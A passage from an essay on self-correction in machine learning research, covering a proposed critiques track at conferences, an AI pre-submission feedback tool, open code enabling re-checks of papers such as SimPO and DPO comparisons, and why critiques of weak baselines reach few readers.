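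One paper proposes a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences. Researchers could submit critiques of their own or others' published work, and researchers whose work is criticized could take part in the review. The authors prefer this name to "reproducibility" because a result can be repeatable and still support a misleading conclusion, for example when a method is compared with a weak baseline. They would leave ordinary reviewing as it is, because they doubt that conferences can find enough qualified reviewers or give them enough time. They acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence on how critiques fare.

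Conferences have since taken smaller steps. Voss reports that NeurIPS 2026 let authors choose a type of contribution and told reviewers to judge novelty by the standards of that type, which allows for negative results. That could help a team whose own variant failed, but it does not create a forum for criticizing published papers.

Conferences also offer authors feedback from an AI tool before they submit. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report that at ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of it. The figure covers only authors who answered, and new experiments don't necessarily change a conclusion. Still, a missing seed or a weak baseline is much easier to fix before submission than after publication. Reviewers never see the feedback, so authors can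 ignore it.

### Competition and open code

The field arguably already corrects itself quickly. Many groups release their code and trained models, so critics can start checking the results immediately. Qu and colleagues could re-score Meng and colleagues' models with a new judge because anyone can download them. *Spurious Rewards* drew public criticism of its baseline within the year it appeared, and its authors later revised their explanation. Some of the deep reinforcement learning papers went six years without a comparable check. Coding agents should make such checks even easier.

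Competition does less to correct underrated baselines. A team that has invented a new loss benefits from showing that SimPO is worse than Meng and colleagues reported, but showing that DPO is better than people think would make the team's own method harder to publish. The study that doubled IPO's published score compared existing losses.

We can tell whether a team copied a baseline or left out a seed, but not why. The team may have wanted a publication, followed the custom of the field or lacked a free GPU. Tuning the baseline and repeating the runs would fix the comparison in each case.

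Even a sound correction may reach few of the people who read the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network). The critique has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes. Critics also focus on famous papers, so an obscure DPO variant may never be re-tested.
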